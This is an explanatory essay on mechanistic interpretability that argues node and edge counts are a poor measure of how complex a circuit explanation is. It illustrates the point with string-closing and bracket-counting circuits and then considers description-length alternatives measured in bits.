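# Measuring how complex a circuit explanation is, beyond counting nodes and edges

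## What is a circuit explanation, and what does it mean to call one complex?

A circuit explanation is an account of how a small part of a neural network, called a circuit, produces one of the network's behaviours. It identifies the circuit and describes what its pieces do and how they combine. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They have to do this because nobody writes down the rules a network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, without recording what any of the numbers is for.

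Circuit explanations range from easy to nearly impossible to follow, and it would be useful to measure this difference. Researchers usually count the units or connections in the circuit. That count depends heavily on how they divide up the network, and less than one would hope on how hard the explanation is to understand. To find a better measure, we first need to be clear about what a circuit is and which part of an explanation the word "complex" describes.

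### From layers of numbers to a graph

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the same for every input, but the numbers the layers compute, called activations, depend on the input. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

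Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The head multiplies the current position's query by the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the products into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It is made up of neurons, each of which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a nonlinear function. The residual stream is a list of numbers at each position. Both kinds of layer add their output to it, entry by entry, and all later layers take their input from it. Each entry in the list is called a channel.

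A network's computational graph represents each component as a node and each flow of data between components as an edge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph. Its nodes may be components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, or features, which are patterns of activation that stand for some concept. The researcher chooses the granularity, or how finely to divide the network. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, when the nodes are whole heads and MLP layers. There are this many because every component feeds every later one.

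### Ablation, faithfulness and pruning

Researchers find out which subgraph matters by ablating the rest of the model. Ablating a node means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the node's average activation over many inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also uses another option, which takes the activation from a different prompt, called the donor. Zeros can push a model's activations far outside their normal range, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns, and the resulting damage may then have little to do with what the ablated component did.

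A circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives when everything outside it is gone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts a number on this. Take some score *m* for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the right token to the wrong one. Write *M* for the whole model, *C* for the circuit with all else mean-ablated, and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. Then, averaging over a dataset,

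faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)].

If the whole model scored 4, the fully ablated model scored 0 and the circuit scored 3.6, faithfulness would be 0.9. Completeness is the same calculation with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact, and it should be near 0. If it isn't, something outside the circuit was performing the same function.

Pruning means searching for a small circuit that stays faithful. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a common workflow in which researchers score every edge by its effect on the behaviour, then keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally at least 80 per cent faithfulness. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

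All of this concerns how well an explanation matches the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. The distinction matters because two quite different algorithms can give the same answers.

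### A circuit that closes strings

The running example is a small circuit from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then pruned the models for each of 20 simple tasks. Their method attaches an on-off switch to every node and trains the switches to keep errors on the task low with as few nodes on as possible. Nodes that are off stay frozen at their mean activation. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel, which is about as fine-grained as nodes get.

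In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and likewise for single quotes. Given code such as `print("hello`, the model has to predict the matching closing quote.

1. The opening token, `("` or `('`, enters the residual stream as an embedding, the list of numbers that the model stores for that token.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer convert the embedding into two new signals. Channel 985 is a quote detector, positive for either kind of quote. Channel 460 is a quote-type classifier, positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
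3. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote-type classifier as its value. The query at the final position is a constant positive number, so the opening quote gets a high score and the tokens in between do not. The head's output takes its sign from the value at the opening quote.
4. The head writes that output to channel 83. A positive number there favours a closing double quote, a negative number a single one.

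In short, the head finds the opening quote and copies its type. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The evidence for this account is good, though not complete. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, reports that the circuit does the task with the rest of the model removed, and that deleting the circuit's few edges makes the model fail. Channel 83 also fits its label well beyond the task. Across the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose it as an unusually clean case. The "constant" query is a simplification. When the researchers fixed the query at one value, the model's average loss (its prediction error) rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query altogether.

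Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. This test requires that, without hurting performance, any node deemed irrelevant in the explanation can take any value it had in training, and values deemed equivalent can be swapped. Mean ablation checks only a weak version of these requirements.

### Model, behaviour, circuit, account

Calling an explanation complex can mean any of four things: the model is large, the behaviour is hard to specify, the circuit has many parts and tangled connections, or the written account is long or hard to follow. These vary more independently than one might expect.

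Circuits for the same behaviour can differ greatly in size between models. Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and an ordinary dense one with about the same overall loss, on the same tasks, and the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The size of a circuit depends on how a particular model learned the task, so it can't be used to measure how hard the task is.

A simple behaviour can also have a mechanism that is hard to guess. In another of their tasks, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and then applies a threshold. The researchers used this account to find two ways to make the model fail that the task description doesn't suggest. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment makes the model close a flat list with two brackets,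 and a very long nested list dilutes the average until the model predicts only one.

The distinction between a circuit and an account of it is the hardest to maintain. The string-closing circuit has a very short account ("find the opening quote, copy its type") and a long one that lists every weight and scaling factor, but both describe the same graph. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates representation complexity, the bits needed to describe a decomposed model's parts and wiring, from interpretation complexity, whatever else is needed to relate those parts to concepts people have. It then minimises representation complexity as a proxy for both. Part of the justification is explanatory optimism, the conjecture that whatever matters in such a model's behaviour is understandable to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who formulated the conjecture, leave arguing for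 it to future work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges that a short description of the parameters a model uses on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that no principled, general measure of a component's computational simplicity exists yet.

Researchers measure circuits rather than accounts of how they work because such accounts lack a shared formal definition. The glossary in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines a circuit, but for "mechanistic explanation" it gives only a phrase about a symbolic algorithm that we can understand and lists the formal definition as "N/A". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

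### An explanation that is accurate and useless

We need to consider an explanation's complexity as well as its accuracy, because every network has a perfectly accurate explanation that is useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation. Given a network *f* and an input *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*, it is the full trace of the computation, with every multiplication and addition between *x* and *y* listed in order. The trace is also a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

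The models in Gao and colleagues' main comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, so a trace of the string-closing task would contain hundreds of thousands of multiplications per token even in the smallest model. Only a few of them matter, and the trace doesn't mark which. Changing `hello` to `goodbye` produces a new trace, with nothing to show that the model did the same thing both times.

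A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), grades the straightforward explanation against a list of explanatory virtues, properties that give a reason to prefer one explanation to another. The explanation is causal, precise, accurate, consistent and falsifiable, which is enough to make it a valid mechanistic explanation. It fails on unification, because it treats every input separately, and on fruitfulness, because it predicts nothing new. Its main failure is on simplicity, because it does not compress the original weights at all.

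They consider three virtues most important for choosing between valid explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse. The third virtue also depends on simplicity, because an explanation *E* is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* assigns to the observed data and *k* is a measure of complexity. Computing this requires choosing *k*, and they say that how to choose it is an open question. They list three candidates: parsimony (the number of entities an explanation posits), conciseness (its description length in bits), and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). Counting nodes and edges measures parsimony, which they call a weak form of simplicity in their grading rubric. Parsimony is limited because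 it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and because an intricate entity adds no more to the count than a trivial one.

Favoring simple explanations can also mislead, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanatory virtues such as simplicity are signs of truth, but a trained network need not be simple. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A short explanation of such a model would probably be false, yet it would score well on a measure that rewarded only brevity.

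### What a good measure should do

These cases suggest five requirements for a measure of how complex a circuit explanation is.

A complexity measure should ignore relabelling. The string-closing circuit would be the same if its quote detector sat in channel 12 instead of channel 985. The explanation also wouldn't get any harder if the model had two half-strength copies of that channel instead of one, although the number of nodes would go up.

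It should charge repeated parts once. In the bracket-counting model, Gao and colleagues found a head in layer 3 that does essentially the same thing as the one they had already explained in layer 2. A reader who has understood the first needs only a few words about the second. (The researchers removed the duplicate to keep their description short, and rescaled the original to compensate.)

Complexity comparisons should hold faithfulness equal, because otherwise an empty circuit would always be the simplest. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so they pruned every circuit to the same task loss, 0.15 unless they stated otherwise, before comparing sizes. The ablation method also has to match, because a circuit that looks faithful when the other nodes are set to their means may not look faithful when they are set to zero.

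A complexity measure should also be computable. Kolmogorov complexity does well on the first two requirements, at least in theory, but no algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers have to approximate it.

Finally, the measure should predict how much effort readers need to understand an explanation. Compression alone does not guarantee this because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Gao and colleagues' only figure for effort is about one researcher-day per circuit, but that is the time it took to work out and check an explanation, which may be very different from the time it takes to follow one. Effort also varies with the reader. Somebody can understand the string-closing circuit in a minute if they already know what an attention head does, but otherwise they must learn that first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue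 that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers start with and what they want to do with it, so a score for effort is hard to interpret without knowing whose effort it predicts.

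## Why do edge and node counts mislead?

Before counting a circuit's nodes or edges, researchers decide what a node is, pick a set of prompts, choose an ablation method, search for a small circuit that still does the task, and stop the search at some level of accuracy. Each of these choices can change the count a lot, even though the model and its algorithm stay the same.

### What OpenAI counted

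Gao and colleagues used the number of edges as their main measure of interpretability. An edge, for them, is a single nonzero weight joining two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, therefore has 3 nodes and 2 edges. For each model, they reported the geometric mean of the edge counts over the 20 Python tasks, with every circuit pruned to the same target loss. (The geometric mean of 20 numbers is the 20th root of their product. One enormous circuit affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average.)

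The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at every target loss tested, so the result doesn't depend on where pruning stopped.

But some of the gap may come from how an edge is defined. The method prunes nodes rather than edges, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge, however small. If 100 surviving channels feed 100 surviving neurons, a dense model has about 10,000 edges between them, many of which may do nothing for the task, while a sparse model has only the few that training left nonzero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning edges directly would be better.

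They also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and another of their experiments supports this. They forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, to test whether "on" and "off" were enough to describe each node, and measured how much performance on the task dropped. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, which by size alone would make them easier to interpret, but their nodes were generally harder to reduce to on and off.

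### One circuit, several counts

The string-closing circuit's 12 nodes include two channels twice, because Gao and colleagues treat writing to a residual channel and reading from it as separate nodes. They count the quote detector and the quote-type classifier once where the MLP layer writes them and again where the attention head reads them. Counting each channel once would leave 10 nodes.

Most circuit research uses whole heads and MLP layers as nodes. The circuit then consists of one MLP layer and one head. It has three edges: from the input to the MLP layer, from there to the head, and from the head to the output. Many researchers also give each head separate query, key and value inputs. That makes four edges, because the head takes both its key and its value from the MLP layer. (The query is constant, so it needs nothing from the prompt.)

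One can also count every connection of the circuit's main components, whether or not this task uses it. These components are two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel, and 41 edges connect them to the rest of the network.

| What is counted | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, attention channels, and residual reads and writes | 12 | 9 |
| The same, with the two residual channels counted once each | 10 | 9 |
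| Whole heads and MLP layers, with separate query, key and value inputs | 2 | 4 |
| Whole heads and MLP layers, with one input per head | 2 | 3 |
| The four main components and everything attached to them | 4 | 41 |

The size of a whole graph also depends on how its edges are counted. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP layer. If every component sends one edge to every later component, and the token embedding and the output count as components, there are 11,611 edges. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately raises the total to 32,491. This split is reasonable because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out, the three inputs are distinct computational pathways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts only the edges that run into a head from an earlier head or MLP layer, which gives 10,296.

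Two programs can report different edge counts for the same computation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) timed their software against an older library in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The older library included "placeholder" edges in its total, so they had to compare the proportion of edges kept instead of the number.

The percentage of edges a circuit keeps can also mislead, because models' full graphs differ in size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits for the same copying task in several Pythia models. The Pythia-1b circuit keeps 9.4 per cent of its model's edges, and the Pythia-410m circuit keeps only 4.3 per cent. But Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads, so its full graph has about 10,000 edges, compared with 81,000 for Pythia-410m. The Pythia-1b circuit therefore has about 940 edges, while the Pythia-410m circuit has about 3,500.

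Dividing a model into finer nodes usually makes the counts larger. Gao and colleagues mention earlier circuits, built from learned features, that had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. The choice between two fine-grained units may matter less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites recent evidence that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of features, but calls it an open question whether this holds across models.

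### Where the pruning stops

In the copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a threshold. The researchers tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step up or down from the threshold they chose changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three, about as much as the threshold itself changed. Their main functional result, how well edges found on one group of prompts help on the others, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

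Two circuits can differ in edge count because different thresholds were used. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have graphs of the same size, 80,581 edges, but the smaller model's circuit has about 3,500 edges and the larger model's about 2,100. The threshold was 2.5 times higher for the larger model, which could account for the whole difference, so the counts don't show that the larger model copies in a simpler way. The larger model's circuit was also a worse match to the full model, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 0.50 compared with 0.29.

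Edge counts also depend on the choice of prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rare tokens kept 3.2 per cent of the edges, and those found on very common tokens kept 2.5 per cent. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model does extra work for rare tokens. The edges shared by most of the token groups were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest, and the tests found no reliable evidence of different computations. The size difference also didn't carry over to a second task, subject–verb agreement.

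Repeating the search also gives different edges. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits ACDC found from two fresh samples of the same group of tokens shared on average only about 38 per cent of their combined edges. ACDC seems to pick one of many interchangeable subgraphs.

### Ablation and token positions

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

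The same model can have two correct circuits of different sizes, depending on the ablation method. One example is a tiny transformer that computes, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. A compiler produced its weights from a short program, so the algorithm is known exactly. One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the tokens. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with one from another input, where the positions are the same, so removing the edge loses nothing. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the edge has to stay in the circuit.

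An earlier study tested three search algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation. It treated the larger circuit as the correct answer, and all three algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the smaller circuit, which they all recovered perfectly.

A lenient ablation can also make a circuit look smaller by leaving part of the mechanism running. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name. Ablating by swapping activations within a pair leaves the name unchanged, so the search leaves out the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, the researchers got good scores much more easily this way but found the circuits unsatisfying. They used mean ablation instead,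 which produces much more complete circuits.

Researchers sometimes count fewer edges than they test. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this with keeping only the selected edges, and finds that the looser test raises apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes only the looser test needs more edges than its count includes.

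Token positions raise a similar problem. Gao and colleagues decide once whether to keep each node and apply that decision at every position, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does the same for edges. Other researchers count the same edge at two positions as two edges. Counting this way can make a circuit more specific, since the string-closing circuit needs its two neurons only at the opening quote. It can also make the count depend on prompt length. The bracket-counting circuit averages over all earlier tokens, so it would need another edge for each additional token, even though a program would need only one line to compute the average.

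A circuit description that specifies positions can also leave out important parts. Miller and colleagues re-tested a published position-by-position description of a circuit that completes Python documentation. The scores were low when the ablation followed those positions, which suggests that the circuit performs significant computation at positions the description omits.

### What a count leaves out

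Gao and colleagues describe the bracket-counting circuit as more complex than the string-closing circuit, but it looks simpler in their diagram, where it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The string-closing diagram is complete, while the bracket-counting diagram leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7. These channels and neurons have 1,217 edges connecting them to the rest of the network.

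Leaving them out was reasonable because layer 3 largely duplicates layer 2, and the final MLP layer can be removed if one channel is scaled to compensate. For this task, that MLP layer's neurons therefore do little more than multiply a number by a constant. Counting each neuron separately would greatly overstate how much there is to understand.

A count doesn't show which parts of a circuit are redundant, and finding out takes further experiments. Gao and colleagues replaced the layer 3 signal with a linear function of the layer 2 signal. The model's loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the signal. They warn that merging nodes in this way can hide superposition, in which a network packs several concepts into the same nodes.

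A count also gives every part the same weight. Gao and colleagues' pruning left a few nodes that had a negligible effect on the loss, and each adds as much to the total as the quote detector does. A node that is either on or off also counts the same as one whose exact value matters. For example, one node in the bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful levels (outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list), and some attention keys grow steadily through the text.

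A circuit's nodes can also be used for other tasks. The string-closing circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges attached to its main components. The six channels in the simplified bracket-counting circuit have 283 attached edges, and the seven in the circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that somebody could understand the string-closing circuit without any examples of the task, but think this would be difficult for the other two. In this very small sample of three circuits, the number of attached edges is a better guide to the difficulty than the number of edges in the circuit.

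One circuit can contain two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixes addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looks for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Circuits found for either task alone failed on the other. The mixed circuit recovered 92 per cent of the full model's performance on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 70 per cent on boxes, compared with 60 per cent for the boxes circuit. About 28 per cent of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit. All three circuits contained the top 5 per cent of the model's edges, so they are equally complex by edge count.

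### The smallest circuit is hard to find

If researchers agreed on the unit, the prompts, the ablation and the threshold, the natural measure would be the size of the smallest circuit that meets the threshold. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding this circuit is intractable in general.

For MLPs with single neurons as the nodes, one problem is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless P = NP. It remains hard even if the network has only a few layers. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe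 to be harder still. Under standard assumptions, there is also no fast algorithm that guarantees a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms.

An easier problem is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. One can be found quickly by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The resulting circuit works, and that last neuron is essential, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to this easier problem and unlikely to solve the harder one, which would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

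In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván give an example of how removing parts one at a time can fail. Node A does the task alone. A second node always outputs +1 and a third always outputs −1, so they cancel. Removing either of these two makes the answer wrong, so a search that tests single nodes keeps all three, although A would be enough. If the researcher merges the two constant nodes into one, the same search can delete the merged node. The circuit then shrinks from three nodes to one because the researcher divided the network more coarsely.

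These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have some structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

In practice, the quality of the search affects the size of the circuit it finds. Gao and colleagues' learned pruning found much smaller circuits, at every target loss, than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores. They also tuned the search separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. The results were generally poor at first and dramatically better by the end, so someone who stopped after the first few runs would have reported larger circuits for the same models.

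### Scoring circuits at many sizes

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to use many. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduce a benchmark for circuit-finding methods that does this. For each method, they build circuits that keep at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the model's edges. They measure the faithfulness *f* of each circuit and plot it against the proportion of edges, *k*. Two scores summarise the curve:

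CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, so zero is best. They differ when a circuit does the task better than the full model, which can happen if pruning removes components that made the right answer less likely. This raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD.

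Mueller and colleagues compare circuits with different kinds of nodes by converting everything to edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including some of its neurons counts as including the same fraction of those edges. For example, if a component has 768 neurons and 100 outgoing edges, a circuit that includes 192 of the neurons counts as including 25 edges.

This conversion is a convention, and it affects the rankings. In one of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A method that scores edges got a CMD of 0.03, a similar method that scores nodes got 0.38, and random circuits got 0.75. Mueller and colleagues think that node-based circuits do badly because each node counts as so many edges.

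The two scores also depend very little on small circuits. Half of the range of *k* lies between 50 and 100 per cent, and only a hundredth of it lies below 1 per cent. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent of the edges is about 325, so circuits small enough for a person to read barely affect the scores. This could be one reason why EAP-IG, a method that ranks edges using gradients, does best overall on MIB but poorly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In that paper, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Mueller and colleagues designed the scores to compare methods, not to measure how complex an individual circuit is.

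### When a count is informative

Once a circuit has been found, counting its edges takes almost no work, and two people who use the same definition will get the same number without having to judge what a node means. This makes counts useful for comparing many models on many tasks, which nobody could do if each circuit took a researcher a day.

Edge and node counts are most useful when everything else is fixed. Gao and colleagues trained models of different sizes and sparsities, then pruned them all using the same node type, tasks, ablation and target loss. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones had lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits. Because the counting rules were the same throughout, they can't explain that trend.

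The size of the difference also matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving the threshold by one step changed circuit size by a factor of two or three, so a 30 per cent difference between two studies means almost nothing. A 16-fold difference at every target loss is much harder to dismiss.

Finally, a count is an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that does the task. If researchers find a circuit with 9 edges, the smallest has at most 9, however they found it. A large count doesn't prove that the smallest circuit is large, because the search may have missed a smaller one. Gao and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that sparse models have small circuits than that dense models lack them.

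## How many bits does it take to state the explanation?

The string-closing circuit has 3 edges or 41, depending on what counts as an edge, because a count ignores how much each edge represents. An alternative is to measure the explanation's description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the whole explanation to someone else in a code that both sides have agreed on. Intricate parts then take more bits than trivial ones, as long as the message has to describe the parts.

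### A message in two parts

Minimum description length, or MDL, is a principle for choosing between models of some data. It favours the model that lets somebody transmit the data in the fewest bits. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same inputs, and Alice wants to tell Bob the outputs. She uses a two-part code, which means that she sends a model *M* and then the data *D*, encoded with the model's help. The length of her message is

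*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*).

Suppose the inputs are 1,000 unfinished Python strings and the outputs are their closing quotes. Without a model, Alice needs one bit per string to say whether the quote is single or double, or 1,000 bits. Suppose instead that she can send the rule "match the opening quote" in 100 bits, but 10 of the strings contain typing errors that break it. She needs about 10 bits to say how many exceptions there are and another 78 to identify them, because there are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose 10 strings from 1,000. The total is about 188 bits. A longer rule that also predicted the errors would reduce the total only if it added fewer than 88 bits.

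The 100 bits for the rule depend on the code. In the best code for a given set of probabilities, an item with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so choosing a code amounts to deciding in advance how likely each item is. If Alice and Bob had agreed that matching quotes was one of four equally likely rules, sending it would take 2 bits. Shaw and colleagues point out that the choice of code can be arbitrary and that it determines which models the principle favours.

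In interpretability, the data to transmit is the network's behaviour, and the explanation takes the place of the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* calls the explanation's length its complexity. The second term, the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's mistakes, measures faithfulness. Ordinary MDL minimises the sum of the two lengths because a scientist with noisy data can't tell how much of the misfit is noise. Interpretability researchers have the network itself, so they can set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it.

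### Naming edges

The simplest explanation to encode is a bare list of edges. If the full graph has *N* edges and the circuit has *k* of them, there are C(*N*, *k*) possible circuits of that size, and identifying one takes log₂ C(*N*, *k*) bits if all are equally likely. A 100-edge circuit takes about 960 bits in a graph of 30,000 edges and about 1,800 bits in a graph of ten million, because each edge has to be picked out from more possibilities.

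Bits also put the two Pythia copying circuits in the same order as their edge counts, which the percentages of edges kept did not. The Pythia-1b circuit costs about 4,500 bits and the Pythia-410m circuit about 21,000. (The circuits came from searches that anybody could have stopped earlier or later, and bits do nothing about that.)

Changing the granularity shows why naming the edges isn't enough. In models the size of those in Gao and colleagues' main comparison, naming the string-closing circuit's 9 edges would take between 160 and 196 bits. With whole heads and layers as nodes, the circuit has 4 edges, and naming 4 edges in a graph the size of GPT-2 small's takes only 55 bits. But one of those nodes is an entire MLP layer, which has about 4.7 million weights in GPT-2 small, so Bob would know where to look but have almost no idea what the layer does.

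These figures are upper bounds because they treat every set of edges as equally likely. The edges of a real circuit form paths, so a shorter code would first specify a few nodes and then specify which of the edges between them are in the circuit.

### Wiring, components and concepts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* charges for the parts as well as their connections. It draws a model as a diagram of boxes, each of which performs some function, joined by wires that carry data. The compositional description length of an explanation is then

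*L*(wiring) + Σ *L*(component) + *L*(interpretation),

where the sum runs over the boxes. The first two terms make up representation complexity, which depends only on the model and how the researcher has divided it up. The last term is interpretation complexity, which also depends on the reader's concepts.

The framework also rules out empty explanations, such as describing a component as "a mathematical function", a description that is true and takes few bits. To count as faithful, an explanation must contain enough detail for a reader to rebuild the function of every component it covers, to within a chosen error.

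The main theorem is that the compositional description length is at least the length of the shortest description of the explanation. Bob can rebuild the model from the wiring and the components, and if he also has the interpretation, he can work out the explanation. A message containing all three is therefore enough to describe the explanation, though a shorter one may exist. Since the theorem gives only an upper bound on the shortest description, reducing the compositional description length doesn't guarantee that the shortest description has become shorter.

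Dividing a model more finely makes each box simpler but adds boxes and wires. If the total complexity of the boxes and wires falls and the model still does the same thing, the new division is a compressive refinement. Whether the explanation has improved also depends on interpretation complexity. According to the paper's parsimony criterion, a refinement gives a shorter total exactly when the saving in representation complexity is at least as large as any increase in interpretation complexity. This only rearranges the definition, but it is useful because it shows that interpretation complexity must be measured too. According to the paper, researchers have mostly succeeded in reducing representation complexity, and interpretation complexity is less explored.

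The paper gets round this by choosing a comonotonic code, which gives the shortest codes to the representations that are easiest to interpret. Every compression then also makes the explanation easier to interpret, so the criterion holds automatically. But building such a code requires knowing which representations people find easy, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the measure. The paper suggests favouring sparse, low-dimensional and hierarchical representations, which is a reasonable guess.

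### A classifier in 1,744 bits

An appendix to the paper calculates representation complexity for a small linear classifier. The classifier takes 64 numbers, in groups of 8, 24 and 32, and outputs a score for each of two animals and two colours. The code uses 8 bits for every parameter and 16 for every box or wire.

The crudest description has one box, a matrix with 4 rows and 64 columns. In the second description, a matrix reduces the first two groups of inputs to four numbers. One box turns these into animal scores, and another combines them with the last group of inputs to give colour scores. The third description is the same, except that the colour box uses only the last group.

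| Description | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Colour box also reads the four shared numbers | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Colour box reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

The number of bits falls at each step, and the last description is also the easiest to follow because it keeps animals and colours separate. The paper calls its code naive and says that the direction of the change matters more than the exact numbers.

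The second step removes parameters and a wire, so it saves bits however many each one takes. The first step removes 48 parameters but adds 7 boxes and wires, so it saves bits only if a box or wire takes less than about seven times as many bits as a parameter. If each box or wire took 55 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would be shorter than the second description.

The naive code also uses 8 bits for each parameter, whatever its value. The second step saves 80 bits, 64 of them by deleting eight weights that had no effect on the outputs. If those weights were all zero, a code with a short codeword for zero would have used very few bits for them, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

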